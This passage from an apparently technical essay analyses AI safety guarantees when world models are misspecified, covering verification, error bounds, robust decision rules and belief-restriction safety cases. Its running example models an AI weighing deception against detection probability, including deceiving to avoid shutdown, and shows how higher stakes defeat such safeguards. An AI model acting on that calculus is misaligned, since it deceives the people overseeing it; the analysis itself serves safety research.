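where C is the sum of the reciprocals of three gaps between the weights. If each gap is 10, C is 0.3. With both errors at 0.01, the limit is 1.5 percent. If ε_model rises to 0.1, the limit becomes 12.3 percent, and if it rises to 1, the limit exceeds 100 percent and tells us nothing. Because ε_model is the largest error in any situation, an assessor cannot establish it by showing that the learned function is accurate on average.

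### Verifying a system against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The system can remain a black box. For a machine that synthesizes DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens.

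Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the possible dangers. If the real process is outside the model, the proof can still be mathematically correct, but its conclusion may not hold in reality. Suppose a specification allows a failure risk of at most 0.2. A verifier will approve an action if its world model gives a risk of 0.1, but reject the same action if the model gives 0.6.

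Xu and colleagues argue that under this approach, if the agent's model class is misspecified, a policy can pass verification within the agent's "subjective reality" and still be catastrophic. They also criticize the definition as static, because it concerns a fixed policy and a fixed model and does not cover what the agent may do as it learns. They propose instead that a system is safe if none of its Berk–Nash rationalizable actions is unsafe.

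The point about misspecification matters, but it applies to a different model. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier uses the world model, and the agent may have entirely different beliefs. The agent capped at 0.1 would fail verification against an accurate model. It would pass if the assessor's model shared the agent's error, which is perhaps most likely when the model and the agent learned from the same data. The alternative definition has a similar weakness, because an assessor needs an accurate account of both the objective process and the agent's model class to apply it.

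Their point about learning is stronger. A proof about today's policy may not apply to the policy the system learns later. Dalrymple and colleagues partly allow for this, since their world model is supposed to include all relevant future effects of the system. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. But modelling how a system will learn is much harder than checking a fixed policy.

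Rationalizability restricts only long-run behavior, so an agent that deceives people 50 times before it stops could satisfy Xu and colleagues' definition and still violate a specification that forbids even one deception. Their condition is therefore not strictly stronger, although they describe it that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss errors in the world model and want the model to include its own uncertainty. They give a simple example in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is about 37 percent for 1,000 steps. To raise it to 99.9 percent for the same number of steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

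They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if its world model appears inaccurate. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup. Monitoring helps more with errors that show up in ordinary observations than with rare disasters, which may not occur during monitoring or may be catastrophic the first time.

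One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators can then examine and challenge the assumptions. Another reply is that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because it suggests only that a good model could exist inside a powerful AI system, not that an assessor will have one that people can understand and check.

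### Bounds that weaken with the size of the error

Other work also tries to limit the damage from a wrong model instead of assuming the model is right. Suppose that, for every state and action, the probabilities of any next-step event under the model and the real process differ by at most ε, so their total variation distance is at most ε. We can then pair a run of the model with a run of the real process so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the real probability of harm within n steps is at most the model's probability plus 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

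In the running example, a model has a risk of 0.1 and the real risk is 0.6, so the distance between them is 0.5. For one attempt, the limit is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the real risk. For two attempts, the model gives a 0.19 chance of at least one failure, and the limit is 0.19 + 0.75 = 0.94, while the real chance is 0.84. For ten attempts, the limit is no longer useful because it is above 1.

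*RECREG* (2026) uses a related result to keep a learning agent away from unsafe states. Controlling the error over H steps requires the distance between the agent's learned model and the real process to be at most a fixed allowance divided by H, for every state and action. A guarantee for ten times as many steps therefore requires a model that is ten times as accurate.

To use these bounds, an assessor must know how large the error is, which depends on the objective process. *Deep SPI* (2025) estimates the error from data. Its method guarantees, with high probability, that a new policy improves on the old one by a certain amount, minus a term for errors in the learned world model. It measures these errors in the situations that the old policy encounters, which is practical but less informative about a policy that reaches new situations. A guarantee of this kind therefore also has to limit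 how far the new policy can depart from the old one.

How accurate does the model need to be? *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers an agent that fails at certain goals in reality but appears competent in a wrong model. Suppose each goal takes up to ten steps and a perfect agent would always succeed. If the real agent succeeds less than half the time but achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible result in the model, the paper's formula implies that at least one transition probability in the model is wrong by more than

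(0.5 − 0.1)/((2 − 0.1) × 10) ≈ 0.021.

If an assessor could show that every transition probability was correct to within two percentage points, they could therefore rule out a false pass of this size. For 100 steps, each error would have to be below about 0.2 percentage points.

A small error in predicted value can also reverse the ranking of two actions. If the real risk is 0.46 and the model's estimate is 0.44, the risky action is actually worth 8 but appears to be worth 12, so the agent prefers it to a sure 10. The agent loses only 2 per round by doing so. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) still counts a model as unsafe if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies. That standard makes sense if the worse action is unacceptable in itself, but it can be much harder to meet than a limit on the loss.

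How the agent uses its model also matters. If the model misjudges the value of every policy by at most ε, an agent that chooses the policy with the highest predicted value loses at most 2ε, because it may overrate its chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that no such limit exists for arbitrary black-box agents. In its example, three actions have real rewards of 0, 0 and c, and the model changes one of the zeros to a tiny positive number. An agent might choose the action worth c with an accurate model and one worth 0 with the slightly wrong model, or the reverse. Its reward then changes by c, however small the error. An assessor who doesn't know how a language model uses its predictions therefore cannot infer that small errors will have small effects.

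*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of bounds on how much data a learner needs, warns that bounds based on realizability guarantee nothing when the class is misspecified, and that the algorithms may then produce bad policies with no sign that anything is wrong. Some methods avoid this problem by relying more directly on measured performance. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, certify the expected performance of a weighted mixture of policies even if the class does not contain the best policy. However, they are usually looser when the class is correct, and a bound on average performance may be of little use if the main concern is a rare catastrophe.

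Other methods correct the model during use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a system that estimates its world model's prediction errors from live observations and adjusts its safety estimates to compensate. This is meant to reduce overconfidence in dangerous situations without assuming the original model was correct. The adjustment still depends on evidence of the error appearing in the observations before the system does something irreversible.

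An agent can also stay safe when its model is wrong. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies agents that plan for a set of possible next states. Its main guarantee assumes that the real next state is always in the set. If it isn't, the agent still stays safe as long as the worst state in the set is at least as dangerous as the real one. In the running example, a guardrail that wrongly estimates the risk at 0.7 still blocks the risky action if its threshold is 0.45.

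## How should an agent decide when all its hypotheses may be wrong?

A guardrail that overestimates a risk stays safe because it happens to err on the cautious side. An agent can also be cautious on purpose, by choosing actions that would still be acceptable if its hypotheses were wrong. Esponda and Pouzo describe this approach as an emerging line of research in the theory of misspecified learning, although control theorists and macroeconomists have used such decision rules for longer.

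*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, an agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Under ambiguity, it has several models and doesn't know how much weight to give each. Under misspecification, its models may be flawed in ways it doesn't know. A prior deals with ambiguity by supplying the weights, but expected utility doesn't account for misspecification.

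### Three rules in one notation

Let u be the payoff from an action and E_θ its average under the hypothesis Q_θ. In the running example, an agent that believes the risk is 0.3 values the risky action at 40 and the safe one at 10, so it takes the risk if it maximizes expected utility.

Maxmin expected utility values an action by the worst hypothesis in the class:

V = the minimum over θ in Θ of E_θ[u].

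Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989, and the idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. If the agent considers risks from 0.2 to 0.4, the risky option is worth 20 in the worst case, so the agent takes it. If the range extends to 0.5, the risky option is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent chooses the safe option.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single reference hypothesis and imagine an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution P. The opponent wants to lower the agent's payoff but pays a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence from the reference. The value of an action is then

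V = the minimum over P of {E_P[u] + λ × KL(P ‖ Q_θ)} = −λ log E_θ[exp(−u/λ)].

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−u/λ) and rescaling. With λ = 500, this multiplies the probability of failure by 1.22 and that of success by 0.82, which raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.39. The risky action is worth 22 at that risk, and the penalty adds 9, so its value is about 31 and the agent takes it. With λ = 50, the same departure from the reference carries a smaller penalty, so the opponent raises the risk to 0.96. The action is then worth −92, and the penalty adds 50, so its value is about −42 and the agent refuses. A smaller λ therefore means more doubt, and the agent's choice changes at about λ = 156.

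The agent's expected payoff can be lower than this value. At λ = 160, the opponent chooses a risk of about 0.6, at which the risky action is worth −20. Adding the penalty of almost 31 raises the agent's valuation to 10.7, so the agent takes the action. A maxmin agent whose range included a risk of 0.6 would refuse it.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two rules. Their agent has a set of "structured" models, which it takes seriously for scientific or practical reasons, but it fears that none of them is correct. It applies the Hansen–Sargent formula to each model and uses the lowest result:

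V = the minimum over θ in Θ of −λ log E_θ[exp(−u/λ)].

| Rule | Believed risk | λ | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.3 | – | 40 | Take it |
| Hansen–Sargent | 0.3 | 500 | 31 | Take it |
| Hansen–Sargent | 0.3 | 200 | 17 | Take it |
| Hansen–Sargent | 0.3 | 50 | −42 | Refuse |
| Maxmin | 0.2 to 0.4 | – | 20 | Take it |
| Combined | 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | −5 | Refuse |

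In this example, with λ = 200, it takes both doubt about which model is right and doubt about the reference model to stop the agent. As λ grows without limit, the rule that combines the two doubts becomes maxmin. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that maxmin is the only version of their rule under which the agent always follows its models when they agree on which of two actions is better. In that sense, a maxmin agent can doubt each model individually while still trusting them as a group.

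The axioms involve two rankings. The first puts one action above another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after an allowance for error in that model. This often leaves two actions unranked. With λ = 200, for example, the risky action is worth 41 if the reference risk is 0.2 and −5 if it is 0.4, so it beats a sure payoff of 10 under one model but not the other. The second ranking must compare every pair of actions, and an axiom called caution requires the agent to take the sure payoff when the first ranking doesn't decide between it and a risky action.

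### What the penalty can correct

The Hansen–Sargent rule can lead an agent to the better action even when its hypothesis class is misspecified. After many failures, the agent whose hypotheses allow a risk of at most 0.1 settles on 0.1 and values the risky action at 80. With λ = 50, the rule lowers that value to 7.5, so the agent prefers the guaranteed 10, even though it still cannot believe the true risk of 0.6.

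The rule also accounts for stakes, which don't affect which hypothesis fits best by KL divergence. In the earlier example of a rare disaster, the agent accepted a losing bet because its best-fit hypothesis put the chance of disaster at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. With λ = 200, the imaginary opponent raises that chance to about 0.015, because even a small increase greatly reduces the agent's expected payoff. The value of the bet drops from 0.90 to −1.9, and the agent declines.

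But the penalty is infinite for any P that gives positive probability to an outcome the reference rules out. An agent whose hypotheses all put the risk at exactly zero values the risky action at 100 for every λ. So the rule protects against wrong probabilities, but not against an outcome that is missing from the model.

### Doubt that responds to evidence

A fixed λ ignores how well the models have done so far. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes doubt depend on their record. His agent updates its weights on the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, computes the Hansen–Sargent value under each hypothesis, and averages these values. It also measures misfit, which is how much more likely the past data are under the best alternative in a much wider set than under the best hypothesis in its own class, on a log scale. In the notation used here, its λ is

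λ = c / (average misfit per round),

where c is a positive constant. (Lanzani's own λ is the reciprocal of this one.) In the long run, the average misfit approaches the KL divergence of the best-fit hypothesis.

For example, suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4. Because 0.4 fits better, an expected-utility agent ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. For Lanzani's agent, the average misfit approaches 0.081. The agent then stays out if c is below 0.2, even though it still thinks tails is more likely.

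Lanzani wants a decision rule to be safe and consistent. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the most it could guarantee. It is consistent if the agent does nearly as well as possible when its class contains the truth or something very close to it. Maximizing expected utility can be unsafe, as in the coin example, and permanent maxmin can be inconsistent. With a suitable c, Lanzani's rule is both safe and consistent, provided that one hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does and that data from any action would identify it. In some problems, no rule that reacts much more strongly or much more weakly to misfit can be both.

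How strongly a misspecified agent reacts to its models' failures also determines where it can settle. If it is too lenient, it can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no doubts. If it is too demanding, repeated failures lead it to choose the action with the best worst case over almost every possible process. Lanzani's rule falls between these extremes and leaves the agent with permanent but moderate doubt.

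The agent may also never settle on one action. Suppose it considers only risks of 0.05 and 0.1 when the true risk is 0.6. Each risky round adds about 0.75 to the total misfit on average, while safe rounds add nothing, because every hypothesis predicts them perfectly. The agent refuses the risk once λ is below about 52. Its average misfit then falls with each safe round, its doubt fades, and it tries the risk again. With c = 10, it takes the risky action in about 26 percent of rounds forever and averages 2.3 per round when it could have had 10. With c = 1, it takes the risky action in about 2.6 percent of rounds. Lanzani's safety theorem does not cover this case, because the agent learns nothing about the risky action by taking the safe one.

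Lanzani finds the same pattern in a model of monetary policy. A central bank's models explain the effects of a conservative policy well, so it grows confident in them and tries an aggressive policy. But it has overlooked that this policy makes inflation more variable. The surprises make it doubt its models again, and it goes back to the conservative policy.

Doubt of this kind reduces some errors and worsens others. People who mistake a progressive tax for a proportional one work too much, and doubt makes them work less because working less reduces their exposure to a tax bill they can't explain. This may be why, in survey evidence cited by Lanzani, about 40 percent of people hold beliefs that match this mistake but fewer act on them. But a buyer who overlooks the link between a seller's price and the quality of the goods already bids too little, and doubt can make the buyer bid even less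 or leave the market.

An agent also has little reason to doubt its hypotheses until their errors show up in its data. Once the overconfident worker's effort reaches 0.618, the worker's forecasts match output exactly, so the doubts fade and the mistake remains. An agent facing a rare disaster has little reason for doubt until the first one happens.

### Which wrong models survive a rival?

An agent could instead keep an alternative model and switch to it when it fits the data better. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that switches when the data are more than α times as likely under the alternative as under the original model, where α is greater than 1. The agent switches back if that ratio falls below 1/α.

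In her example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are (a + talent) × demand, and the effort costs a × (a + 0.5). True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1.

An artist who underestimates their talent as 0 cannot settle on a level of effort. At an effort of 1, average sales are 4, which implies a demand of 4 and makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, average sales are 6, which implies a demand of 3 and makes an effort of 1 look best. No single level of demand fits both averages, so the evidence for a correct rival model keeps growing and the artist eventually adopts it, however large α is.

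An artist who overestimates their talent as 2 can stay wrong forever. If they make no effort, their sales average 2, which is exactly what they would expect if demand were 1, and at that demand making no effort is the best choice. The correct model explains these sales no better. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if it has a self-confirming equilibrium like this one, the agent can reach and stay in that equilibrium, and the prior weight on the hypotheses supporting the equilibrium is greater than 1/α.

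The supermartingale argument behind Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm helps explain the figure 1/α. Let w be the artist's prior weight on a demand of 1. As long as the artist makes no effort, that hypothesis predicts sales as well as the truth does, so the data are at least w times as likely under the artist's model as under the truth. The likelihood of the data under any rival, divided by their likelihood under the truth, starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average. This ratio would have to reach at least αw to trigger a switch, and the chance that it ever does is at most 1/(αw). With α = 20 and w = 0.6, this is about 8 percent.

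Lowering α makes it easier to leave a wrong model, but also easier to abandon a correct one after misleading data. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, even the true model may not survive if the agent can compare it with an unlimited number of rivals, because one of them may fit the noise.

People may also copy a model because it leads to higher payoffs, even when another model fits the data better. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which models spread this way. In one example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, with average payoffs of about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60 respectively, and face a tax with two brackets. Workers who think the tax is proportional choose 5. A few workers then adopt a model with a rising tax rate, which fits the data better. But their data come from incomes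 near the boundary between the brackets, so they overestimate how steeply the rate rises everywhere and choose 3. Their average payoff falls, so the cruder proportional model persists.

Neither selection by fit nor selection by payoff reliably removes a wrong model. In these papers, self-confirming equilibria survive both, because an agent that already perfectly forecasts the data it sees can't improve its fit by adopting a better model.

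### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case idea to an agent like AIXI. The agent collects its models of the world in order of posterior weight, starting with the most likely, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and chooses the plan with the highest score. The agent keeps an ordinary posterior and is pessimistic only when it chooses, unlike an agent whose beliefs are pessimistic by design.

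Suppose the agent gives weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to three models in which the risk is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. With β = 0.95, it keeps the first two models. The worst value of the risky action under those models is 40, so the agent takes the risk. With β = 0.98, it keeps all three models and the worst value is −20, so it refuses.

A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn much on its own, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be human. It does this when it believes the mentor might do better than its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

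They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers did not think of.

1. For an event E, consider a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E first happens and gives the lowest possible reward from then on.
2. Until E happens, both give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights.
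3. The true environment's weight is unlikely to fall very far, by the supermartingale argument, so the twin's weight is unlikely to either.
4. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the twin in its set, and any plan that would cause E looks terrible in the worst case.

Leike and Hutter used almost the same twin to trap an agent in a bad policy, but here the twin protects the agent because the mentor supplies experience the agent would not seek on its own.

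The proofs assume that the agent's class contains the true environment, and the second proof also requires it to contain the twins. Without the twins, an agent that considered only risks of 0.05 and 0.1 would value the risky action at 80 or more at every β. The theorem also gives no protection against a harmful action that the mentor routinely takes, because that action is not unprecedented.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

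Infra-Bayesianism, which the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can leave anything the agent doesn't understand unspecified. The agent values an action under each hypothesis H_i by the worst distribution in the set, then averages these values with prior weights w_i:

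V = the sum over i of w_i × (the minimum over P in H_i of E_P[u]).

In the earlier example, only the even bits of the sequence follow a computable rule: each repeats the previous bit. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express this rule alone, as the set of all distributions for which it is true. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each even bit it predicts correctly, it can get the maximum reward under this hypothesis, whatever produces the odd bits.

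In the running example, a hypothesis might be that the risk is always between 0.5 and 0.7 but can change in any way between rounds, even in response to the agent's past actions. The worst case is worth −40, so the agent plays safe. The hypothesis is true as long as the real process stays within those limits, even if that process is uncomputable or the agent can't simulate it.

Learning is more complicated than with ordinary probabilities. If the agent updated each distribution in the set and then planned for the worst one, it might make a plan and later abandon it, because the worst distribution can change as observations come in. Kosoy and Appel's update rule avoids this by also tracking what the agent would have received if events had gone differently.

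The truth still has to belong to at least one of the sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves learning guarantees for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions, each with its own unknown set of possible distributions. The guarantees assume that these sets come from a known class, and they measure the agent's payoff against the best worst-case payoff rather than the best payoff it could actually have had. If the only true hypothesis is that the risk lies between 0 and 0.6, the agent can satisfy the guarantee by always playing safe, even if the real risk is 0.2 and it gives up 50 a round.

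### Can caution paralyse an agent?

The Hansen–Sargent agent with a believed risk of 0.3 and λ = 50 also forgoes 50 a round if the real risk is 0.2. As λ approaches zero, the value of any action approaches the value of its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. An agent with that much doubt could hardly do anything useful in a world where most actions have some tiny chance of ending badly.

An agent that refuses a risk also stops learning about it, like the walker who avoids the grass. In Ba's model of investors, extreme pessimism about the market is therefore more likely to persist than extreme optimism. Ba also cites a result by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues that ambiguity aversion makes an agent more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium.

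The objection is strong against a fixed, high level of doubt. One answer is a mentor, if a competent one is available and has time to help. Another is Lanzani's rule, which lets doubt fade as the models prove accurate. But fading doubt also makes the agent with risks of 0.05 and 0.1 return to an action that has repeatedly failed. That may be tolerable if each failure means a loss of 100, but not if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

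### Does choosing λ bring the problem back?

All these rules require the designer to get something right. Most of them are examples of what Armstrong describes, where researchers expand a wrong model until they can defend it.

| Rule | What still has to hold |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | One of the models is true, or is at least as pessimistic as the truth about the chosen action |
| Hansen–Sargent | The truth is not too far from the reference, which rules out nothing that happens |
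| Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues | The truth is not too far from at least one model, and that model rules out nothing that happens |
| Lanzani | A wider set of alternatives contains the truth, and the data reveal the misfit |
| Cohen and Hutter | One of the agent's models is true |
| Infra-Bayesianism | One of the partial descriptions is true |

Some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, Lanzani's wider set can include every distribution over them for each action, so it is certain to contain the truth if the process stays the same over time. A partial description can also be true when no complete one is available.

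λ is hard to set because it is measured in units of payoff. If every payoff in the running example were ten times as large, an agent with λ = 500 would behave like the present agent with λ = 50 and refuse the risk. A designer who sets λ in small-scale tests may therefore get a much more cautious agent when the payoffs are larger. The constant c in Lanzani's rule is also hard to set, because the theorem guarantees a suitable value for each decision problem but not a single value that suits all of them.

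The choice of models also affects the choice of λ. With λ fixed, adding models can lower the value of an action but never raise it, so an agent that considers more models seems more cautious. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that a larger set might justify less fear that all the models are wrong, and so a higher λ, but their axioms do not determine how much higher.

Still, the original problem does not come back in full. The Hansen–Sargent value V is a minimum over all distributions, including the true one, so

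real expected payoff ≥ V − λ × KL(truth ‖ reference).

For the agent capped at 0.1, with λ = 50, the right-hand side is 7.5 − 50 × 0.75, or about −30, and the risky action's true value is −20. The bound weakens as the reference gets worse, whereas Bengio and colleagues' guarantee disappears if the true theory has no prior weight. To use the bound before the agent acts, an assessor needs a limit on the divergence between the reference and the truth, and must get it from a source other than the agent's own model.

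## Can a safety case rest on what an agent is able to believe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Xu and colleagues suggest basing this argument on the agent's model class. If no belief the agent can hold makes a harmful action look worthwhile, an agent that acts on its beliefs will never take that action, whatever it observes. To use this argument, an assessor must show that the class excludes the dangerous beliefs for all the payoffs the agent might face, which requires some way of finding out what the agent can believe.

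### Changing the rewards or changing the beliefs

The objective process, the model class and the utility function together determine which actions are Berk–Nash rationalizable. Xu and colleagues call a system safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe, and describe two ways to achieve this.

A designer can change the environment, for example by arranging feedback so that corrections usually win approval and agreement usually does not. Xu and colleagues consider this brittle, because sycophancy becomes rationalizable again if the agent meets users who give different feedback.

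Subjective Model Engineering instead limits what the agent can believe. In the deception model, the probability of detection must be above the break-even point under every hypothesis the agent can hold. If break-even is 0.45 and the lowest detection probability among its hypotheses is 0.6, the agent prefers honesty under all of them, even if the real security system catches nobody.

This method often misspecifies the hypothesis class on purpose, since an agent whose lowest hypothesis is 0.6 can never learn that the real risk is 0.2. It is also stricter than long-run honesty requires. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include risks above and below break-even eventually stops deceiving if the real risk is above break-even, but it may deceive several people first. The restricted agent never deceives anyone, which is the best reason for the restriction where even one deception would be unacceptable.

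### Three untested proposals

Xu and colleagues propose three ways to restrict a real system's beliefs but test none of them. In their experiments, they tried to set the agents' beliefs with written instructions, but the language models may have just followed the instructions without adopting the beliefs.

One proposal splits the system into a module that estimates risk and a planner that chooses actions, and builds the module so that its estimate cannot fall below a floor. But the planner may not treat that estimate as the actual risk. Suppose the module can report only risks from 0.9 to 1, and developers train the planner on the results of its actions. If attempts with a reported risk of 0.91 nearly always succeed, the planner can learn to treat 0.91 as a sign of safety. The method therefore also requires a planner that has no other way to estimate risk and does not learn to reinterpret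 the module's output.

Another proposal is to add many examples of failure, ambiguity and caution to the pre-training data, so that the system starts with almost no weight on optimistic hypotheses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the composition of pre-training data among the model's alignment improvements. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because OpenAI also changed other parts of the training, and it measures behavior rather than what the model can believe.

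Giving a hypothesis a tiny weight is also very different from giving it none. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the risk of detection is 0.1, and the rest to the hypothesis that it is 0.6. If the agent reads of eight deceptions in a row that nobody detected, its average estimate of the risk falls to about 0.40, and deception looks better than honesty.

The third proposal is to find the internal circuits that represent the probability of detection, and either disable them or hold their output above break-even. The sycophancy experiments discussed earlier show that editing a model's internal activity can change its behavior, though sometimes with side effects, such as less agreement with well-established facts. They do not show that an edit can make a model unable to hold a belief, since the model might represent the same information elsewhere. Disabling the circuits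 could even backfire, because a system with no estimate of the probability of detection might act as if the risk were zero.

### How higher stakes undo the restriction

Xu and colleagues describe limits on belief as robust to the real risk, but the break-even probability still depends on the payoffs. If successful deception pays 1,000 instead of 100, break-even rises to

(1,000 − 10)/(1,000 + 100) = 0.9.

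An agent whose hypotheses start at a risk of 0.6 is then no longer safe, because at that risk it values deception at 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 100 = 340, far more than the 10 it gets for honesty. If the real risk is 0.6, this estimate is correct and the agent will keep deceiving. If the real risk is 0.95, deception is worth −45, so the agent may try it but will eventually stop.

If the lowest risk an agent can imagine is l, it is certain to prefer honesty only when the reward for success is less than (10 + 100l)/(1 − l).

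| Lowest risk the agent can imagine | Success payoff at which honesty is no longer certain |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,900 |
| 0.999 | 109,900 |

No floor below 1 is enough for every possible payoff. Break-even also depends on the payoffs for detection and honesty. With a success payoff of 100, break-even also rises to 0.9 if the detection payoff is 0. If the honesty payoff is -50 instead of 10, perhaps because an honest report would lead someone to shut the agent down, break-even is 0.75.

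A designer could deal with large rewards by capping the utility function so that no success counts for more than 100. The safety case would then rest on the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs, and the assessor would have to check both.

### What a false belief costs

A pessimistic agent may stay honest because it believes it could be detected, even when there is no risk of detection. Xu and colleagues call this a missed opportunity, but a designer who wants honesty loses nothing. The belief becomes a problem when it also affects the agent's other decisions.

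Suppose an agent doesn't attack a company because it cannot put the chance of detection below 0.9. The same limit makes it bad at defending the company. Say the company expects one attack a year, which would cost $1 million if undetected and nothing otherwise. Its security system catches 60 percent of attacks, so the expected loss is $400,000 a year. The agent estimates the loss at no more than $100,000, so it advises against spending $200,000 a year on a system that would catch every attack and prevent the full $400,000 loss.

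The false belief may also be hard to maintain. Suppose the real risk is 0.1, none of the agent's hypotheses puts it below 0.6, and the agent reads reports of other agents' attempts. After about six reports, the data are typically more than 20 times as likely under the real risk as under 0.6. A strict Bayesian would still settle on 0.6, but an agent that compares its model with rival models, like the artist in Ba's example, might abandon it. Designers generally want an agent to notice when its model is wrong, but that ability would undermine this safeguard.

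It may be possible to get the same caution without the false belief. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's, which is pessimistic only when it chooses an action, could tell the company that its system catches 60 percent of attacks and still evaluate its own deception as if detection were almost certain. Nayebi's approach works through the agent's preferences instead. If designers can edit an agent precisely enough to impose a floor on one belief, they can perhaps edit its preferences about as precisely. The main reason to use the false belief is then that an assessor might find it easier to verify.

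### How much does behavior reveal about beliefs?

An assessor might try to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer could learn this way, even with unlimited data. They assume the agent maximizes expected utility under an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. They ask which actions the observer can rule out when the environment changes.

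Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe which type a patient is. A helps two of the types and B helps three, so the AI prefers B. A second drug then brings every patient's blood pressure to a level that only two of the types had before. Nothing changes for those two types, and B helps both while A helps one. For the other three types, the data don't show what either treatment does at the new level.

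The past data fit two causal models equally well. In the first, B would now help 80 percent of patients and A 20 percent, so the AI would choose B. In the second, B would help 40 percent and A 80 percent, so the AI would choose A. Since both models would have led to the same behavior in training, the observer can't tell which one the AI has learned.

An observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. Suppose the new condition already held in a share q of the training cases, whatever the agent did. In those cases, one action succeeded at a rate s and another at a lower rate r. In the remaining cases, the observer has to allow that the change could make the better action always fail and the worse one always succeed. Without further information, the observer can therefore rule out the worse action only if

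q × (s − r) > 1 − q.

With success rates of s = 0.9 and r = 0.3, q has to be above 0.625. Even with s = 1 and r = 0, q has to be above one half. For example, if people supervised a system in 99 percent of the recorded cases and someone then removes the supervision everywhere, an assessor cannot rule out any action from those records alone.

Further information can narrow the possibilities. An assessor might know that no hidden factor affects both the presence of supervision and the results, or might remove supervision at random and record what happens. But if the agent knows only that something will change, not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the assessor can't rule out any action, whatever the data. They also prove that behavior alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

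Real systems may be harder to predict than these results suggest, because the theorems assume that the agent's beliefs about the training environment are correct. That assumption excludes the agent capped at 0.1, which is wrong about the risk of an action it takes all the time. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents whose beliefs are approximately correct. In the medical example, if the agent's probabilities can differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, A's maximum possible advantage over B rises from 0.4 to 0.55.

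### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

For agents that can pursue many different goals, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtained a more encouraging result. Their agent can observe everything relevant in an environment with finitely many states. Each of its goals is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine every transition probability P in the environment to within

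√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

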